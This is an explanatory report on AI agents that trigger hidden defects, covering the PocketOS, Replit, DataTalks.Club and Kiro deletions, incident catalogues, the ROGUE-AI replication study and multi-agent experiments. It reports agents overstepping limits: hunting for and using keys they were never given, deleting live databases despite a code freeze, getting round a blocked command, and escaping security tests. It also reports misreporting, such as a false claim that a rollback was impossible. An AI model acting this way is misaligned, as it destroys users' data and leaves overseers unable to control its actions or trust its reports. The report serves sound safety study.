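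A smaller incident shows how a slow spread limits harm. On 20 February 2026, a new clean-up task at Cloudflare sent another program a request with an empty value, which the program treated as a request for everything. As Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, the task then began deleting customers' blocks of internet addresses. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks. Withdrawing them all would have taken more than three hours at that rate, so about three quarters of the blocks were unaffected. If the task had acted on every block at once, as Cloudflare's settings did in November, stopping it after 50 minutes would not have saved any of them.

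### What changes when the automation can choose

Knight's router could do enormous damage, but only by sending orders. It could not look for a password, raise its own limit or try another way into the market. The other programs were also limited to repeating steps that programmers had written.

An agent can look for another way to do a task when the first one fails. Suppose the accounting firm uses a simple script to clean up its old files, and the script's account lacks permission to delete client folders. The script stops with an error. An agent might instead search the drive, find the reporting tool's key in the shared note and use it. The clerk did the same, but an agent can try many such workarounds in the time she took to find one.

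An agent could therefore shorten the time a defect stays harmless in a way that fixed automation mostly did not. Power Peg stayed harmless until people reused its flag and missed a server in an update, but an agent that improvises can start using a forgotten key without anyone changing the system. None of the four cases involved an agent, so they can't show how often this happens.

After an incident involving its AI coding tool Kiro, Amazon correctly argued that misconfigured access controls can cause incidents with any developer tool, "AI-powered or not". The clerk with the broad key is an example. But agents may still trigger such defects more often, or do more damage before people stop them.

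### Which lessons carry over

Removing unneeded code and access is useful with or without agents. Knight could have deleted Power Peg in 2003, and the accounting firm could replace the broad key with one that only allows reading files. The case for removal is stronger with agents, because an agent may find something that nobody ever uses.

People also need permission to stop a system before they understand what is wrong with it. AWS's engineers switched off the faulty automation in every region when they knew only that it contained a race condition. DynamoDB kept running in the unaffected regions with its addresses frozen, and AWS had a fix in all regions by 28 October. A company that relies on agents would need to know which of its services could keep working if it paused all its agents for a week.

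An off switch may contain a latent defect. Seventeen days after the November outage, Cloudflare's engineers used a kill switch to disable an internal testing tool. They had never used the kill switch on the type of rule involved, and it triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for many years. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the bug affected customers who accounted for 28% of its web traffic, and that engineers reversed the change after about 25 minutes. A company should therefore test its way of stopping agents on the kinds of work they do, before it needs to stop them.

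Gradual release carries over less well to agents. CrowdStrike adopted it for detection rules, and Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes a system that releases most settings changes in steps and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. It works for fixed software because a rule that crashes the first hundred machines will probably crash the next million. An agent might work perfectly for the first hundred employees and then misread the next one's request. Gradual release should still catch a new model that misbehaves often, if the model does real work at each stage. Knight had installed its new code a few servers at a time, but this revealed no problems because the programme that would use the code had not started.

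Simple counts are also less reliable for catching an agent's errors. The SEC suggested that Knight could have compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it, which would have exposed the error quickly because the router did only one thing. A company can count an agent's refunds in the same way, but if the agent emails a client list to the wrong person, counting emails won't reveal the mistake.

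The hardest lesson to apply to agents is how to prevent a repeat. CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs, added a check and could then state that the same scenario was "incapable of recurring". If the accounting firm deletes the key from the shared note, the agent may still find another route. Damage done by an agent is also harder to undo. Cloudflare restored most of its traffic in November with an old copy of one file, whereas an agent may have edited documents, sent messages and changed permissions during a single task.

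An agent may be safer than fixed automation in one respect. Power Peg made almost 19,000 trades for each customer order, and its code had no way to flag this as odd. An agent might have stopped and asked. AI tools can also help people with diagnosis, which is slow. After the AWS outage, Howard's team gave its logs to Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, which quickly narrowed the search to the right few minutes. It then pointed to a failure at 6:49 UTC, but the outage had begun at 6:48, so this failure was an effect of the problem and the engineers still had to find the cause.

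## What happened when deployed agents met hidden defects?

AI agents have already triggered hidden defects at companies. In four cases between July 2025 and April 2026, an agent with an ordinary task deleted something important, which an existing weakness in permissions or backups made possible. All four organisations got their data or service back, two of them only because a cloud company had kept a copy that its customer didn't know about.

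### PocketOS, 24 April 2026

PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post he published about 30 hours later.

A coding agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It came across login details that didn't match and chose to fix the problem by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It searched for the key it needed, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the company's live customer data, and the request erased both the data and the backups in nine seconds.

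This could happen only because four weaknesses were present together. The login mismatch was the least serious, because such mismatches are common and developers normally just correct the login.

Crane had created the key for adding and removing web addresses, but it also allowed deleting any volume in the account. He says that Railway gave no warning of this, and that its customers couldn't limit a key to particular operations. Railway disputes part of this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that Railway did offer keys that worked in only one workspace or project, but that the steps for creating a key didn't make the choice obvious, and the easiest route gave access to everything. Apart from an option for outside apps, Railway's settings limit where a key works but not what it can do there, so Crane's complaint partly stands.

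The third weakness was that Railway's API deleted volumes immediately, without asking for confirmation. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Railway had introduced this grace period for whole projects in *Changelog #0230* (March 2025) and later extended it to volumes, so the website and the API had differed in this way for at most 13 months. Simplified code in Abdelwahab's earlier post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, deletes a volume immediately unless the request specifies a delay.

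Finally, Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, and its documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes them. Both this and the instant deletion were documented behavior rather than bugs, so engineers who tested the software against its specification would have found nothing wrong. They are closer to what Reason called latent conditions.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the deletion had taken only nine seconds. If the website's grace period had applied, he would have had almost two days left to stop it. The next morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

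According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Crane announced on 27 April, three days after the deletion, that Railway had recovered the data. Engineers used off-site backups that Railway keeps for disasters such as a fire in a data centre. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Railway then gave deletions through the programming interface the same 48-hour grace period, also delayed the deletion of backups, and promised to make it clearer what each key permits. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) says it made the changes because an agent calls the next tool where a human would hesitate before a bad command.

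A customer had made nearly the same mistake eleven days before the agent did. On 13 April, antjanlaban wrote "I deleted the wrong one" in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, after using the same deletion call on one of two conflicting volumes and losing live data. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the grace period applied only to deletions made through the website. Railway did not change the interface in response to this loss, but it did after Crane's post about the agent's mistake spread widely.

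### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs apps from plain-English instructions. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, had been building an app with it for about nine days. He had ordered a freeze, so the agent was supposed to change nothing without his permission. But it ran commands that deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the agent's later admission that it had done this "without permission during an active code and action freeze".

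Replit's agent was already developing the app on the live app's database, and the freeze existed only as text in a conversation. Wang and colleagues describe such a prohibition as "a request the agent weighs against others", which is quite different from withholding the permission. These weaknesses were only days old in Lemkin's app, though Replit's customers had presumably been exposed to them for longer.

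Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He said Replit had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically and was working on a mode that would let the agent plan without changing code.

The agent had also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back. He tried anyway, and the rollback worked. A false report like this can make the damage last longer, because people may stop looking for a way to undo it.

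### DataTalks.Club, 26 February 2026

DataTalks.Club runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, its founder, Alexey Grigorev, gives an hour-by-hour account of the loss. He was using Claude Code that evening to move a different website to AWS.

Grigorev managed the course platform with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems according to written files. Terraform keeps a list of everything it has created in a state file. Grigorev had recently changed computers and left this file on the old one, so when the agent ran Terraform at about 10 p.m., the list was empty and Terraform began to create everything a second time.

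Grigorev noticed the long list of new systems and stopped the agent. He told it to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile copied an archive containing the old state file from his other computer. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, so Terraform's list now described the live course platform. The agent then proposed running `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything on that list, because this was simpler than removing only the duplicates. Grigorev had not noticed that the list had changed and let the agent go ahead.

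By about 11 p.m. the platform's servers, network and database were gone, along with two and a half years of students' work. AWS had deleted the nightly backups along with the database. Grigorev paid for a better support contract, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS found a copy that he couldn't see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One restored table contained 1,943,200 rows.

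Fortune (2026) traced the incident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but that was one of several mistakes. Grigorev had put the new website into the existing Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had no deletion protection on the database and had never fully tested whether he could restore it. He also told Rootly, in *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, that he had switched off the agent's permission prompts. The state file had been missing only since he changed computers, but the other weaknesses may have been as old as the platform.

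The agent had argued against combining the two projects, but Grigorev overruled it. So the agent had spotted one of the weaknesses before it helped trigger the harm.

### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

The fourth case is the least certain, because Amazon and the *Financial Times* disagree about it. GeekWire compares the two accounts. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system in mid-December. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. A senior AWS employee called this and another outage "small but entirely foreseeable".

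Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", a role with the wrong permissions. It said the event briefly interrupted AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions. It added that no customer had contacted it about the interruption and that it had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon also called the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

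Wang and colleagues, relying on an entry in a public incident database, add that Kiro was fixing a bug with an engineer's elevated permissions, which let it avoid the usual requirement for two people to approve a change. This is compatible with Amazon's explanation, since the role permitted too much and the agent used those permissions. Neither account includes how long the role had been set up that way.

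| Case | Weakness already present | Dormancy | Harmful action | Time to harm | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Shared database; freeze only in words | Days, in this app | Deleting the live database | No figure published | No figure published |
| Kiro | Role with too many permissions | No date published | Deleting an environment | No figure published | About 13 hours |
| DataTalks.Club | Missing state file; backups tied to the database | Since a recent change of computers; perhaps years for the rest | `terraform destroy` | Within about an hour of starting work | 24 hours |
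| PocketOS | Over-broad key; instant deletion; backups in the same volume | Under 13 months for the gap in deletion rules; no date for the key | One deletion request | 9 seconds | About 3 days |

Recovery at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club took far longer than the harm itself, and both customers had to depend on another company's staff for it. A person who deletes a database by mistake faces the same wait. But the agent left less time to interrupt the work while it was still searching for a key or unpacking the wrong file.

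### A reckless agent or ordinary access errors?

Crane's post supports a harsh view of the agent. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a key it had not been given, guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment, and did not check. Replit's agent disobeyed a direct order. Amazon may be right that a person could have made Kiro's mistake, but Gizmodo points out that an AI agent made it in this case.

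Grigorev doesn't blame Claude. He told Rootly that if he had been working by hand, he would not have unpacked his live state file into the working folder and then run the destroy command, because he knew exactly what that would do. But the agent was doing those steps, so his knowledge didn't prevent the accident.

The other view is that all four incidents were ordinary access errors. Railway's interface would have accepted the command from any program with that key, and a script with the wrong volume number would have destroyed the data just as quickly. No rogue agent was involved when the forum user chose the wrong volume on 13 April. Grigorev saw the destroy command and allowed it. On this view, the agents exposed the same kind of mistake that fast automation has exposed for years, and companies should fix their permissions and backups whether people or programs use them.

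The agents' own explanations don't help much in deciding between these views. Crane published a long statement in which the agent listed the rules it had broken, which he called a confession. But the agent wrote it after the deletion, when asked why it had done it, and a language model can produce a convincing explanation whether or not it matches what led to the action. One of the rules it quoted also banned destructive *git* commands, which change the history of a software project. Deleting a disk at Railway is not a git command, although the rule's purpose plainly covered it.

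The companies' explanations also call for some caution. Amazon sells AI agents and Railway wants agents to use its platform, so both have a reason to blame permissions. Crane had customers to reassure and had contacted lawyers. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

The two views are partly about different periods. The size of the damage at PocketOS depended almost entirely on the key, the instant deletion and the backups, and any fast program could have caused as much. But an ordinary script would have stopped at the mismatched login. This agent looked for another way to reach its goal and found a key that its owners thought was for web addresses. It probably shortened the time before the key caused harm, although somebody might have misused the key later. At DataTalks.Club, the agent and Grigorev triggered the harm together. There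 is too little public evidence to tell how much Kiro contributed. A replication of the Replit case and a catalogue of 199 incidents are more direct tests of how much agents contribute.

All four responses dealt at least partly with access or recovery. Replit separated its databases, Railway added a grace period, Amazon required a second person, and Grigorev added independent backups and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. He doubts that blocking particular commands would be enough, because he had read about an agent that couldn't use the usual deletion command and wrote a small program to delete the files. For anything serious, he recommends that the agent have no way to reach the live database.

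### What 695 incidents add

Four well-known cases cannot show what usually happens, but new ones continue to appear. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in September that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A person spending 30 seconds on each file would have needed 400 hours.

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University assembled a much larger collection of 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026. On 17 June 2026 they copied two public databases of AI incidents, which together held 3,754 records. They searched these for the names of 98 agent products, an "agentic" tag, and words such as "agent" in the titles, and had 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They then checked each candidate against its news sources and excluded 255, for example because no real agent was involved or no harm had occurred.

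Two of the researchers sorted a random 200 of these incidents by what had gone wrong between the agent and the people around it. After more than sixteen rounds of revision, the team had 12 categories, which it calls failure modes. They include the agent doing more than the user asked, the user having no time to stop it, and nobody being able to undo the result. An incident can involve several modes.

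The researchers also rated each incident as low or high autonomy. At low autonomy, the user takes part in every contribution the system makes, as in a conversation with a chatbot. At high autonomy, the agent makes and carries out decisions itself, while the user assigns the task, approves proposals or watches. They rated 453 incidents low and 242 high. When two researchers independently rated a fifth of the incidents, they agreed almost every time.

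All 12 modes occurred at both low and high autonomy, but autonomy changed the form they took. A low-autonomy example of "no effective repair" is Microsoft Copilot repeating a false claim about a German journalist three days after the claim had been removed. A high-autonomy example is Google's Antigravity agent, which was clearing one project's temporary files when it deleted an entire drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin.

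This finding doesn't mean that supervised and unsupervised agents are equally dangerous. The researchers built their categories from a collection of mostly low-autonomy incidents, and they acknowledge that a collection weighted towards autonomous agents might have produced different categories. Broad categories also make it easier to find an example at each level of autonomy. The collection includes voice assistants, companion chatbots and a car's driver-assistance system, so most of it has little to do with an agent triggering a bug or a misconfiguration.

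The counts within each mode are more relevant to speed. People had no useful chance to intervene in 54 of the 242 high-autonomy incidents, or 22%, but in only 6 of the 453 low-autonomy ones, or about 1%. The difference fits what happened at PocketOS. However, the researchers warn against drawing conclusions from such differences, with good reason. High-autonomy incidents are mostly recent, so comparing the two groups also means comparing newer systems with older ones. Journalists may also be more likely to report an agent that destroys something in seconds than one that somebody stopped.

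Wang and colleagues argue that companies can't solve the problem just by lowering autonomy or adding an approval step. The user may approve without understanding, as in Grigorev's case, or the agent may inherit the permissions of the person who was supposed to approve, as may have happened with Kiro. Wang and colleagues conclude that users can mostly only let the agent continue or switch it off, and that they need something in between.

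Agents also create latent defects for others to trigger. In one case from the collection, an agent from Lovable, whose product builds apps, wrote a login check backwards, so it blocked authorized users and let unauthorized ones in. More than 170 apps went online with this bug, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

### What incident reports leave out

The 695 incidents are an incomplete record of what became public. Wang and colleagues took a random sample of 280 records their search had not selected and found that 23 belonged in the collection. If the other unselected records were similar, the search missed about 230 incidents, and the 695 are roughly three quarters of the relevant ones in the two databases. The 23 missed incidents fitted the existing 12 modes.

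Many more incidents never reach a database. Companies don't usually announce failures they caught internally, and failures that nobody noticed can't be reported. The researchers suspect that their collection overrepresents severe cases, consumer products and English-language stories. *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a thread on Railway's support forum, shows the kind of incident that can be missed. In it, the customer johanstivenrengifo reported that he had asked Railway's built-in agent to look into a connection error, and that it deleted his database and the disk with his data. The thread had no replies. Crane's loss became international news partly because he wrote about it well and had many readers.

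Even when incidents become public, the details that would explain them are often missing. Neither database records how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it took after the last human input, or whether anyone could undo the result. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends collecting the agent's activity logs, information about its tools, and the reasoning it wrote down while it worked. Incident databases rarely have these, because reporting is voluntary and the material may contain private data. At PocketOS, the agent's reasoning from before the deletion would be far better evidence than the statement Crane requested afterwards.

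Reports should also give the age of the defect. The table of four cases has only rough values for dormancy because people who write about a deleted database concentrate on the deletion and the recovery. Without the date when someone created a key or set a permission, nobody can calculate whether agents find such defects sooner than people do. Many systems record key creation dates, so this information would often be easy to supply.

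The largest omission is how often agents meet a defect and do no harm. An agent may find an over-broad key and leave it alone, use it only for its intended purpose, or ask its user what to do. None of these would appear in an incident database. Suppose the public learns of 50 serious deletions in a year. If agents came across a dangerous key 5,000 times that year, one encounter in 100 led to a deletion that became public. If they came across one 50 million times, the rate was one in a million. The news would look the same in both cases, but the higher rate would be a strong reason to stop using agents near live data, while the lower one might not be.

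Comparisons with people have the same problem, since journalists seldom check how many databases human administrators delete by mistake. The loss on 13 April would be almost unknown if an agent had not used the same deletion call eleven days later.

Hosting companies could record some of the near misses that incident databases omit. Railway now keeps every deleted volume for 48 hours, so it could count how many deletions its customers reverse and compare those people made on its website with those made through its API. A reversed deletion is usually a mistake that did no lasting harm. Railway would still have to find out which requests came from agents, because a request from an agent with a borrowed key looks the same as one from an ordinary script.

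## Is the agent or the hidden defect to blame?

Both usually contribute, because the defect makes the harm possible and the agent takes the step that causes it. The most direct test is *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, by Wang, Alam and colleagues at Texas A&M University (2026). Their system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds reported incidents offline and lets current AI models act in them. The models repeated the harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the defect and in at most 1% of runs without it. A different team, at Carnegie Mellon, collected the 695 incidents.

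### The same task with and without the defect

A report of an incident usually blames something, such as a shared database. The Texas team treats this as a claim to test. For each incident it builds two copies of a small offline world with the same task. One copy contains the blamed defect, and the other, called the matched control, lacks only that. For each model, the team then estimates

P(harm, with the defect) − P(harm, without the defect).

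If a model causes harm in 5 of 15 sessions with the defect and in none of 15 without it, the estimated effect of the defect is 33 percentage points. The researchers set the defect themselves. This matters because companies with careless settings may also give their agents riskier work, and a comparison between companies could mix up the effects of the two. After each session, ordinary code checks the files, database rows or sent mail for harm, because the agents' own accounts often leave it out.

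In the Replit deletion scenario, the agent receives a software project under a code freeze and a user's report that the project's search for executives is broken. The test and live versions share one database, as documented in a project file. The automated tests begin by recreating the table of executives, so an agent that fixes the search and runs the tests to check its work wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests create the table in a temporary database, so the same command does no harm.

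The five models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. But one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, wiped nothing in its six sessions or in 60 repeats. The team also tried two commercial coding tools, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, three times each. Both stopped to ask for permission because of the freeze.

This supports the claim that the shared database was dangerous, but because the researchers had to reconstruct details missing from the public reports, it doesn't show that Replit's agent destroyed Jason Lemkin's data by running tests.

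### How often current models repeated the harm

AI agents did most of the building. They collected 253 reports, checked them against the most detailed source they could open, and built 108 replications of 96 incidents. A model from a different company reviewed each one. The source checks showed that 76 reports needed a correction and two contradicted their sources. In one of those two, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

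Each model worked through every version of every replication at least three times. When the defect was present, Wang, Alam and colleagues measured harm in 18% of sessions for GPT-5.6-luna, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 25% for GPT-5.6-sol, 31% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 33% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

These averages cover very uneven cases. In 18 replications every model caused harm at least once, in 39 only some did, and in 51 none did. The five current models therefore reproduced 57 of the 108 in the main runs. The team reports reproducing 89%, but that figure includes 39 of the other 51, which it reproduced only later, with older or weaker models or after changes such as restoring a missing product detail.

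The harm rate also depended on the root cause. A replication with two root causes counts in both rows.

| Root cause | What the agent did | Replications | Harm with the defect, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted component | Used a malicious tool, or one that changed after approval | 13 | 49–73% |
| Unchecked authority | Took a serious step that no limit or confirmation prevented | 19 | 29–44% |
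| Goal overreach | Went beyond its task to reach its goal | 9 | 21–45% |
| Wrong target | Acted on the wrong database, folder, recipient or amount | 10 | 17–21% |
| Instruction disregard | Broke an explicit rule from its user | 8 | 0–30% |
| Untrusted instruction | Obeyed text in a web page, email or similar source | 43 | 0–28% |
| Fabrication | Stated something false that somebody relied on | 4 | 0–20% |
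| Failure escalation | Made an error worse while trying to recover | 2 | 0–17% |
| Manipulation | Gave in to persuasion or pressure | 2 | 0% |

Misconfigurations mostly appear under unchecked authority and wrong target. The last three rows include too few replications to say much.

The five models behaved alike in 69 of the 108 replications, far more often than independent errors would produce. Earlier studies of forecasting left open whether models from different companies make the same mistakes when they act through tools. These results suggest they often do, though some replications may be easy or hard for any model.

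Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, caused harm in 12% of sessions with the defect (statistical range 9% to 18%), compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models on the same replications. It also caused harm in 1 of 328 control sessions. The comparison covers only 63 of the 108 replications, because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 and a setup error left out 15. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had also built the replications, which may have helped it recognize their dangers.

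### Most of these accidents had no attacker

The team's catalogue contains 199 incidents in which an agent's own choice caused the harm or carried out an attack. Of these, 72 did damage outside a test or demonstration, and 62 of those had no attacker. Only two of the 72 involved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Researchers concentrate on prompt injection when they demonstrate attacks on agents, and it accounted for 76 of the catalogue's 89 demonstrations.

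The catalogue has 13 incidents without an attacker from 2025 and 77 from January to October 2026. Over the same periods, incidents with an attacker increased only from 50 to 59. More companies used agents in 2026 and journalists paid more attention to them, so the increase in incidents without an attacker doesn't show that individual agents became more dangerous.

The share of incidents without an attacker depends heavily on which incidents are counted. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 public records, of which 92 were attacks that did real harm and 87 were harmful failures without an adversary. It also covers attacks on AI systems and cases where a person acted on an AI's output. The Texas team left those out, along with agents whose owners wanted them to do harm. So the figure of 62 of 72 describes how agents go wrong at ordinary work, and is little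 evidence of how much harm criminals do with agents.

### Warnings worked better than rules

Wang, Alam and colleagues changed one thing at a time in the 7 to 11 replications that each model had repeated most, to learn what would have prevented the harm.

| Change | Sessions with harm, across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| Neutral note after each tool output | 83–98% |
| Note that states the defect | 58–82% |
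| Note that states the defect and its consequence | 1 of 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6; at most 62% for the others |
| Rule repeated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| Safe method available but not mentioned | 67–100% |
| Safe method named in the task | 17–60% |

In the Replit case, the most effective note said that the tests would drop the live database. The neutral note was just as long but did not mention the danger, so the improvement didn't come merely from interrupting the agent.

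The agents seem not to have connected what they read with what they were about to do. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a tool had already displayed evidence of the defect, but the agent did not name the danger before acting in these or the other 100 sessions.

The researchers also returned to the first harmful step in 208 sessions and had the same model choose again, making one edit each time. In 118 of these sessions, at least one edit halved the harm. In 94 of those 118, the task had asked for the step or the agent had never seen the defect. But in 22 of DeepSeek's 49 harmful sessions and 15 of Gemini's 49, no edit helped, not even a warning right before the step.

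Somebody must know about a defect to write such a warning. An administrator who knew that the tests would erase live data could move the database instead. Warnings are more useful for dangerous behavior that a company intends to keep. Railway's documentation, for example, already told customers that wiping a disk would delete the backups on it, and the company could have returned the same warning to any program that tried to wipe a disk.

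Confirmation by a simulated user did even better, with no harm in 135 sessions. But the simulated user approved only actions that the task had asked for, and a busy person can't be expected to be that careful. Alexey Grigorev, for example, saw the command that destroyed his course platform and let it run. GPT-5.6-luna also finished only 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 without a defence. The other four models finished a larger share with confirmation than without, but the two groups of sessions contained different replications.

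### Agents in teams check less

Agents working together may be less likely to catch a problem than one agent alone. Harm was significantly more common with the defect than without it in seven of ROGUE-AI's nine multi-agent replications, compared with 32 of all 108 replications. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

In the main experiment, agents wrote a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower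 for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for the other two models.

The coders mostly stayed within their assigned parts. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did notice. Some agents said another agent should deal with it, some explained it away, and others did nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a psychology term for bystanders leaving an emergency to each other. They point out that staying within an assignment can be sensible, since an agent that takes on extra work may cause harm of its own.

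Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The gap fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the missed patients and tried to fix it. But they only observed these behaviors and did not assign them, so they can't be sure that less checking caused the gap. In a second experiment, with a program that recommends news articles, the same behaviors explained only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in that experiment, at 3 points, so a company can't predict how a team will behave from the model's record on another task.

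Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, and having the project manager write down the safety requirements first. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their agents knew about both goals from the start, so the experiments did not involve a hidden defect. Still, a team that rarely runs the complete program would probably also miss a defect that appears only when the parts work together.

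### Why 18% to 33% is not a failure rate

The experiment's design produced much of the contrast between 18–33% and 1%, so the contrast is weaker evidence that defects cause the harm than it looks. Before testing the models, the team checked that even a deliberately reckless program could not cause the reported harm in a control, so agents had little chance of causing it there. The near-zero rate shows that the controls worked, but it does not show that agents are safe in every system without a known defect.

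The defect was close to necessary for harm in these tests but not sufficient, since most sessions with it ended without harm. Harm needed both the defect and the agent's choice, or as Kumar and colleagues put it, "Agent failures are system failures". There is therefore no fair way to assign a percentage of the blame to either one.

The researchers also chose incidents in which harm had already occurred and designed each task so that normal work would lead to the defect. Testing drivers only on bends where cars have crashed would also give a high accident rate. The 18% to 33% therefore estimates how often an agent causes harm once it reaches a defect of a kind already known to be dangerous, not how often a company's agents will reach one.

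Wang, Alam and colleagues also calculate that differences between replications explain 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models only 2%. This is good evidence that the situation matters more than which of these five models a company picks. It is weaker evidence about models in general, because all five were current. Older or weaker models caused harm in 23 replications where none of the five had, even though the replications were unchanged.

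Neither team put people in the same situations, which is the largest gap. A developer in a hurry might also run the tests in the Replit replication without reading about the shared database. Researchers could give the two versions of the project to a few hundred developers and count how many wipe the live data. If a quarter of them did, agents would be no more careless than people. If only 2% did, the agents' judgement would be a large part of the problem.

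Agents could trigger defects sooner than people even if they were just as careful. Suppose one task in 1,000 involves a certain defect, and people and agents both trigger it in 25% of those tasks. A person doing 500 tasks a year would take eight years on average to trigger it, while a group of agents doing 50,000 would take about a month.

### Better models or better settings?

Some evidence favors waiting for better models. In replications, current models no longer made some older mistakes. A mistaken $441,000 cryptocurrency transfer, for example, recurred only with a weaker model. In another replication, the agent copies files and then deletes the originals, but Apple's iCloud has moved the files online and left empty placeholders on the computer. Codex CLI and Claude Code each lost the files in all three sessions, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 avoided the mistake. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra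 was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions.

But progress has not been steady. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, though the absolute rate was low. Growth in use can also offset improvements in judgement. In the example of 50,000 tasks, agents that triggered the defect in 5% of encounters would still take only about five months to trigger it. To restore the original eight years, they would have to trigger it in only one encounter in 400.

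One argument for better settings is that they can greatly change what an agent does. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 500 harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some passwords. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unauthorized actions in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands, a coding tool that asks before continuing. Switching models within one tool changed that rate by up to 15.9 percentage points. Asking more often did not obviously greatly reduce how much work got done, since OpenHands completed 75% of tasks and Claude Code 70%, though the OpenHands figure excludes runs that timed out.

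After models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of security tests in 2026, experts also blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments that people had built, according to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026). Yet OpenAI's agent escaped through a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and people can't correct a setting or write a warning for a defect they haven't found.

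Settings that target one known danger can also be too narrow. In one ROGUE-AI replication, a check blocked the web addresses that a site had placed off limits. When the researchers moved the data to an address that wasn't on the list, GPT-5.6-luna fetched it in all three sessions. A more precise check worked better against a tool that turned malicious after its user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when approval depended only on the tool's name, and in none of 16 when the system compared the tool's full description at every use.

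The most useful settings probably work even if nobody knows where the defect is. The accounting firm could give its agent a login that cannot delete client folders, block its access to other keys, and hold deleted files for 30 days. A better model might detect that the reporting tool's key permits too much, but with these settings the firm would not have to rely on that.

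## How do unclear instructions and false assumptions become incidents?

A login that cannot delete client folders limits what an agent at the accounting firm can destroy. But the manager's instruction to "clean up the old files" still doesn't define "old," so whoever carries it out has to guess. One reasonable guess is that a file is old if nobody has opened it for two years.

A clerk might make the same guess, but she would probably check first ("So anything from before 2024 can go?"), and the manager would say no. Her question takes a minute and exposes the wrong guess before it does harm. If an agent doesn't ask, nobody finds out what it guessed until a folder is missing.

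Asking is worthwhile when

chance that the guess is wrong × loss if it is wrong > cost of asking.

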